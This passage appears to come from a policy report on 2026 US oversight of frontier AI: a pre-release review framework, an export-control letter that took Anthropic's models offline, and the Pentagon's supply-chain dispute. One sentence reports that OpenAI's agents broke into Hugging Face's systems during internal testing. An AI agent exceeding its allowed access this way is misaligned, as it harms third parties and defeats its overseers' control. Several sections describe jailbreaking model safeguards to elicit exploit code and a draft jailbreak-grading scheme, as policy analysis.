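| 30-day window, rivals wait too and halve the cost of delay | 60 + 120 = 180 | 75 + 20 = 95 | Yes, easily |

The cut from 90 days to 30 may therefore have been a substantial concession. At a cost of 5 a day, this developer would accept a window of up to 32 days. To make it accept 90 days, the government would have to raise *p* from 6% to 20.5%, which means threatening developers that stay out far more seriously. A 90-day window might have needed compulsion to work.

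In this example the developer joins only because of the threat, though no law compels it to, so it is partly right to call the framework voluntary and partly right to call it coercive. With larger benefits or a shorter delay, the same developer might join without a threat, just as OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in their agreements with CAISI in 2025 without one.

The real values are hard to estimate, but the government or the developer can control some of them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. A developer that gives the government a nearly finished model while its own staff are still testing safeguards may lose only a few days of sales. The government can reduce *q* by having officials use the model on the developer's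 computers, so that the parameters never leave the company. Leaks are a serious concern. The NSA lost EternalBlue, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details collected in federal systems could attract attackers.

The most doubtful assumption is that joining always lowers the chance of a forced withdrawal. It probably does for a developer with a well-protected model, because officials who have tested the model are less likely to panic about it. But joining may raise the chance for a developer with a dangerous model and poor safeguards, since the tests would give the government its evidence for acting. For that developer, *p* could be negative. The framework would then attract the companies that least need watching, as happened with the voluntary review of cryptography papers.

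### The case for a light touch

The administration presented the order as a compromise between innovation and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted the administration's partnership with industry to President Biden's "top-down" regulation. The comparison is a little misleading. Biden's order required developers to send the government information about their largest models. Trump's order is voluntary, but it invites developers to hand over the model itself and let officials help choose its first users, which involves the government much more deeply in a company's business.

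Speed is a better argument for the administration's approach. The government finished the framework less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The agencies can also change a benchmark as soon as it becomes too easy for models. If Congress had written a test like UK AISI's The Last Ones into law in April, the test might have been useless by December.

A short window also limits the harm if officials are wrong about the danger. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. If closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months, a 30-day delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead in the market, and a 90-day delay uses up between three-sevenths and three-quarters. The developer can keep training its next model during the delay, so its technical lead may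 not shrink as much, but customers who want the best model can choose only among those already released.

The administration could have kept the benchmark classified and flexible while publishing the rest of the framework, including the review procedure. Developers would then have found it easier to plan for the review, because they would have known its terms before joining.

### A licence in all but name

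The charge of disguised licensing comes from both left and right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published an essay on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release that treated the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. Later that summer, the progressive Center for American Progress made a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, Adam Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because the government now sets the standard, decides who gets early access and influences release dates. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

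Lawyers had expected something like this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and noted the lasting institutions it created, and Mondaq's article predicted that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation almost compulsory. De Mooy thinks the developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI described the limited release as a way to reach general availability sooner, which fits De Mooy's view well.

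For GPT-5.6, the critics have the stronger argument. The White House may be right that no law required permission, but in practice OpenAI needed officials' agreement. It wanted a broad release, had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, and waited until officials were satisfied.

The evidence is thinner for later models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more than three weeks before officials finished the framework, and treated the episode as a stopgap. The framework may have made the system less like licensing than it was in June if it now gives developers a fixed 30-day period with no further government involvement. But if it formalised the approval of individual customers, critics were right that the system was moving toward licensing. Outsiders cannot tell which it did without reading the framework.

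Developers might be better off with formal licensing than with the voluntary framework. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to apply a known standard, and the applicant can challenge the decision in court. In the Bernstein case, the judge struck down the licensing of encryption software partly because it lacked prompt court review. A company that gives in to a telephone call from officials has no decision to appeal, and it may prefer to stay on good terms with them because they will see its next model. Just Security expected the courts to stop any licensing system without a basis in statute, but a court can do so only if someone sues.

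Conner accepts that an administration may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. This seems better than the order's division of responsibilities, because the technical benchmark can stay flexible and largely voluntary while the rare decision to block a release would require legal authority and an accountable official.

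### Who gets early access

A trusted partner can repair its systems early, and it may also improve its products before its competitors do. A security company with two months of early access could find flaws that its rivals cannot, then advertise the results. Because the government helps choose the partners, it can give companies a valuable commercial advantage.

Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the arrangement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Conner imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refusing the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while a competitor backed by the president's family releases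 its own. The James Madison Institute argued more broadly in May that any regulatory choke point eventually becomes a political tool for whoever inherits it.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The White House denies that it is "picking winners and losers", and the treatment of GPT-5.6 somewhat supports that denial. OpenAI had supported the May draft and had no comparable public quarrel with the administration, yet it faced restrictions soon after Anthropic did. Axios concluded that Anthropic was no longer being singled out. But the two companies were not treated equally, since OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

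The secrecy makes the suspicion almost impossible to confirm or rule out. If the government chose the 20 companies for GPT-5.6 because they ran important infrastructure, its best defence would have been to publish their names with a sentence explaining each choice. Anthropic named eleven of its partners when it announced Glasswing, so publishing such names was possible. Some companies may not want it known that they have a powerful hacking model, but the government could let them stay anonymous and still publish the criteria.

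### Risks outside the framework

Other critics think the framework does too little. According to the article on the AI Now Institute's site, which was based on details leaked to the press, it does not address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the framework could fail even within its own scope: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

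The framework also has little influence over foreign developers such as Moonshot AI. An American developer of open-weight models could join, and the period before release matters most for its models. Nvidia, which publishes open models, attended the August meeting, which suggests that officials understood this. But 30 days of testing would do little good if the government found a serious problem and the developer published the model anyway.

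This objection and the complaint about licensing can be reconciled. The government can strongly pressure a few American companies over when they release a model, because those companies could lose customers and fear export controls. It has much less influence over everyone else, and the framework appears to give it little say in what those same companies do with a model before they plan to release it.

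That last gap became important in July, three weeks before officials finished the framework, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. A review that begins when a developer is ready to share its model with partners would have come too late.

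## The export-control letter to Anthropic of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide that evening. Commerce lifted the requirement eighteen days later, after the company had strengthened its safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

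### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

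Researchers at Amazon, another Glasswing partner, found a narrower weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of the report. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

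Accounts differ on what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentions no such request and says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

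The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the text, reports that the letter required a licence for any transfer of the models to another country or to a "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that account, the government, like Glasswing's partners, wanted a head start.

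Anthropic later tested whether Amazon's findings depended on Fable 5. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but a false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the comparison. However, the comparison covers only what the researchers had already extracted. Officials who knew what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards had some reason to fear that a skilled attacker would extract more.

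### What the letter required

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind American controls on dual-use exports, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

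Commerce imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, which BIS can send confidentially and with immediate effect. Such a letter does not bind competitors, even those with equally capable products.

The letter to Anthropic also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a California company that shows controlled source code to an engineer from India has, in law, exported it to India. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad.

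The rule stopped service to Americans too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet connection in Texas does not prove that the user is a citizen, and even if a check had stopped 99.9% of ten million foreign users, Anthropic would still have served 10,000 people illegally. The letter also barred the company's own foreign employees from the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

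S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement with less consultation than it normally needs to grant a licence.

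Four House members, two from each party, had already asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's answer fits the regulation on military intelligence, under which BIS can notify a company directly. It is less convincing for section 4817, which the members cited as the source of the duty to consult.

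Kessler also denied that the letter was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on a risk evaluation and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such work. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the original safeguards gives the letter little support, unless officials were more worried about the underlying model.

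### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Sending a model's parameters abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's customers never receive the parameters; they send prompts to the company's computers and get answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

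BIS had taken a similar view for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Cloud companies planned their businesses around this guidance, which was still on the BIS website in June 2026.

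Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply with an argument about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. But the export rules already accept a comparable risk. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation would also justify limits on mass querying much better than it would justify banning a single question from a Canadian programmer.

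Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This fits the government's fear, since working attack code is more dangerous than access to a chatbot, but it fits the letter badly because Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, including for harmless uses such as help with a recipe. He also did not say which controlled items the models would help anyone develop.

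The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a regulation that covers military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about such users, but calls the extension to every foreign person "without precedent".

Anthropic had a possible defence, because the export rules exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the main objection to the letter, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic cannot easily argue that it has disseminated the model.

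On balance, the critics have the better legal case about customers. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the parameters directly, because they have access to the technology itself. But Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Commerce exempted, which suggests that officials mainly wanted to control use of the models and chose the law that worked fastest.

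No court ruled on whether the directive was legal. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority and that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case soon after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government had similarly changed its encryption rules before the appeals court could rehear the Bernstein case.

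Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but responded to the suit by saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working quickly on a solution. Litigation would have been slow and uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff must show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

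### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, three days after the letter. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Bove, over 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

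Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, Anthropic's customers got a worse product and very little extra security. The government may still have wanted evidence that the company could close a gap quickly when someone found one.

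*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms of the release letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

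Anthropic said it would give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its threat intelligence reports with them before publication. It would also join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

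With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
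- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Officials might score it differently, but they would have to say where they disagreed. In June there was no agreed measure of how serious a weakness had to be before the government should act.

These commitments are hard to call voluntary. In the earlier inequality for the shadow of hierarchy, the cost that a company will accept depends on *p* − *q*, the amount by which restraint lowers the chance of a binding rule. Once Commerce had acted, the rule was in force, so *p* was 1. If Anthropic thought an agreement would reduce the chance of continued controls to 10%, *p* − *q* was 0.9, compared with 0.06 in the invented example of a developer considering the June framework. For the same potential loss, Anthropic would therefore have accepted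 a cost fifteen times as high. It had also recently filed to sell shares, and a ban on selling its best product abroad would have made it less attractive to investors.

Anthropic might have made some of the promises anyway. It had given the government early access to models for nearly two years, and it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But the letter reduced the company's freedom to stop cooperating. Nobody can sue Anthropic for failing to share a threat report, but Commerce can take its models off the market again. The commitments therefore work much like the conditions of a licence, although there is no published standard for judging whether Anthropic has met them. Lutnick's description of the outcome also suggests a licence. Gold, in *White House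 lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Allies and customers abroad

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without notice and usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic and cut off every route to the models at once. Customers can insure against other suppliers' failures or provide for them in a contract, but here the supplier was obeying the law and could not restore the service.

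The immediate damage was probably modest, because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, not long enough to build much around it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The precedent did more harm. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

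The end of the licence requirement also did not by itself restore allies' access to Mythos 5. It removed the legal reason for excluding Glasswing partners abroad, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the model remained limited to selected American organisations while Anthropic coordinated with the US government about restoring it to those partners.

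In August, Woodward and Rogoyski argued that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the June letter showed that another government can revoke that access. If that happens, the country's defenders may lose the best models while its attackers keep using stolen accounts and open-weight models, which no government can recall.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most member states were American allies. Assurances from Washington were never quite enough, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect them to be even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

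The satellite comparison explains the motive well but is less useful for finding a remedy. A group of countries can launch satellites and use them for many years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most states cannot train competitive models, and recommend that these states keep enough computing capacity at home to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and more investment in basic security.

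A domestically run model would be enough for much of the work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, so the paper calls the danger prospective. The danger is greater for an organisation that needs the strongest model to find flaws before attackers do. Even the open-weight fallback carries political risk, since by July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A government that wants this fallback should therefore download the weights while it lawfully can.

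### Export rules after June

After the letter, Commerce published a rule on remote access to computing hardware, but none on access to models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and that BIS was accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

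The chip rule has much of what the June letter lacked, including a numerical threshold, named destinations and a period for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. If BIS needed that authority to control chips in a data centre, it probably also needed it to control a model hosted there.

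The same rule removed the only entry on the export list written for frontier models. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025 to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, but left that rule formally in place until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. By December, developers had a published limit for chips but none for models, and BIS could still send an is-informed letter at any time.

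No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by then. That is only weak evidence that Commerce sent none, because such letters are confidential, and outsiders read this one only after Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### Whether cooperation protects a developer

On one reading, the episode shows why developers cooperate. Anthropic reportedly refused an informal request, lost its two best models and then agreed to do more than before. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI accepted a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler drew the same lesson when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

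The opposite reading is that cooperation gave Anthropic no protection. The company already had a testing agreement with CAISI, had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and had spent weeks working with officials on the executive order. It still received no written reasons and no time to fix the weakness before the licence requirement took effect.

What other developers can learn from the letter depends on whether officials first asked Anthropic to pause. If they did, and explained why, the letter followed a refusal, and other developers could reasonably conclude that complying would keep them safe. Otherwise, a developer could do everything expected of it and still lose its product with little warning. The House members asked Commerce about this in June, including how long Anthropic had had to respond, but the department does not appear to have published an answer.

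Even by the government's account, cooperation before the launch gained Anthropic very little notice, since only three days separated the release from the letter. Cooperation afterwards may have helped more. Eighteen days is quick for a national security dispute, and the joint technical work probably contributed to that speed. It is impossible to say how much, because no developer has received such a letter and refused to cooperate.

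The first reading therefore seems right about how developers will behave, but the second seems right that they can expect little protection in return. Commerce reserved the right to act again should "circumstances change", so it made no firm promise to leave a well-behaved developer alone. The letter may also discourage candour. When a developer invites partners to attack its safeguards, they report the weaknesses they find, and since June the developer has known that such a report could reach officials before it can respond. The government could reduce this fear by promising written reasons and a day or two to fix a reported weakness, with an exception for attacks already under way.

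## The Pentagon as customer and its dispute with Anthropic

The export-control letter was the second heavy penalty that the US government imposed on Anthropic in 2026. The first arose from a contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It asked Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use, Anthropic refused, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

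### Buyer and judge

The Pentagon buys frontier models and also helps judge how dangerous they are. It includes the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers. A model that does well on the NSA's hacking benchmark is more dangerous in the wrong hands but also more useful to the NSA's own hackers.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer. In spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks. By then it was removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

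A customer is in some ways a good judge of a model. Staff who use it every day may find faults that a month of testing would miss, and a paying customer can insist on fixes. But officials who depend on a model have less reason to publicise its dangers.

### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

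These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The department had been content with this arrangement. While the limits were in place, it had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must now allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was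 not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth hardened the department's position on 9 January 2026 by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

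Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

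The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had signed the memorandum that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What the designation forbids

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law allowed. It would have required a bank with a Pentagon contract to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. The two letters were narrower, and each relied on a different statute.

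| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from its national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
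| Result in 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Neither designation stops a defence contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the surviving designation, a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* is more cautious, advising defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Claude too.

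Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

### The California ruling

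Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation, and in August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but objected to everything it had done beyond that.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found a retaliatory motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

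The government replied that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years and had recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The first point is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's January memorandum had changed the policy, and a buyer with a new policy may object to an old term. But a new contracting policy does not explain why the president banned Claude from agencies with no military role, and Lin is persuasive on that point.

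Lin also found that the risk assessment rested on a mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government dropped the claim. The Pentagon could have learned this by asking, so she held that the company had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the penalty.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

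The appeals court was more willing to defer to the military from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

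In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He argued mainly that the statute's word "manipulate" covers training Claude to refuse certain tasks, because Anthropic is deliberately controlling what the product will do. He thought Anthropic's reasons did not matter, though he had "no reason to doubt" that its intentions were noble, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute, like the other, required malicious intent.

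The majority relied on thin evidence. Part of it was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. Lin's order identifies such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it. The majority also relied on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. In the California record, this was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But an update to Claude means a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether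 to install it.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded from largely the same facts that the government had responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give the notice the statute requires, reasoning that notice would have made no difference.

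On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion therefore apparently remained in force in December 2026, while Lin's permanent injunction protected Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

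### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should control the military. Voters choose the officials who run the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits, while Amodei holds no elected office. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether a vital tool will work. Michael testified that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company for permission to make an exception to a limit. If so, Anthropic meant the offer as a concession, but an officer would understandably not want to call a software company in the middle of an operation.

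Anthropic answers that it never claimed a say in military decisions. It sold a product with stated limits, as manufacturers often do, and the Pentagon could buy something else. The company also knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Ruling out a use because Claude is too unreliable for it resembles an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain speed. The analogy fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Anthropic objected largely that the law was inadequate.

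Both arguments can be right. The Pentagon is entitled to insist on unrestricted use as a condition of buying, and Anthropic is entitled to refuse the sale. But neither principle explains why a failed sale should make the company a security risk. Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which is less contradictory than Lin suggests, since an army may reasonably fear depending on a supplier it cannot do without. Michael's friendly email of 4 March is much harder to reconcile with treating the company as a security risk.

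### Penalties and early access

The government went on seeking Anthropic's help throughout the dispute. Before announcing Mythos Preview in April, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed further collaboration at the White House on 17 April. According to press reports that Lin cites, the NSA began deploying Mythos around then. The second designation was in force at the time, so a part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting a new model from a supplier the Pentagon was removing. The phase-out period could have covered continued use of older models, but it is a poor explanation for adopting a new one.

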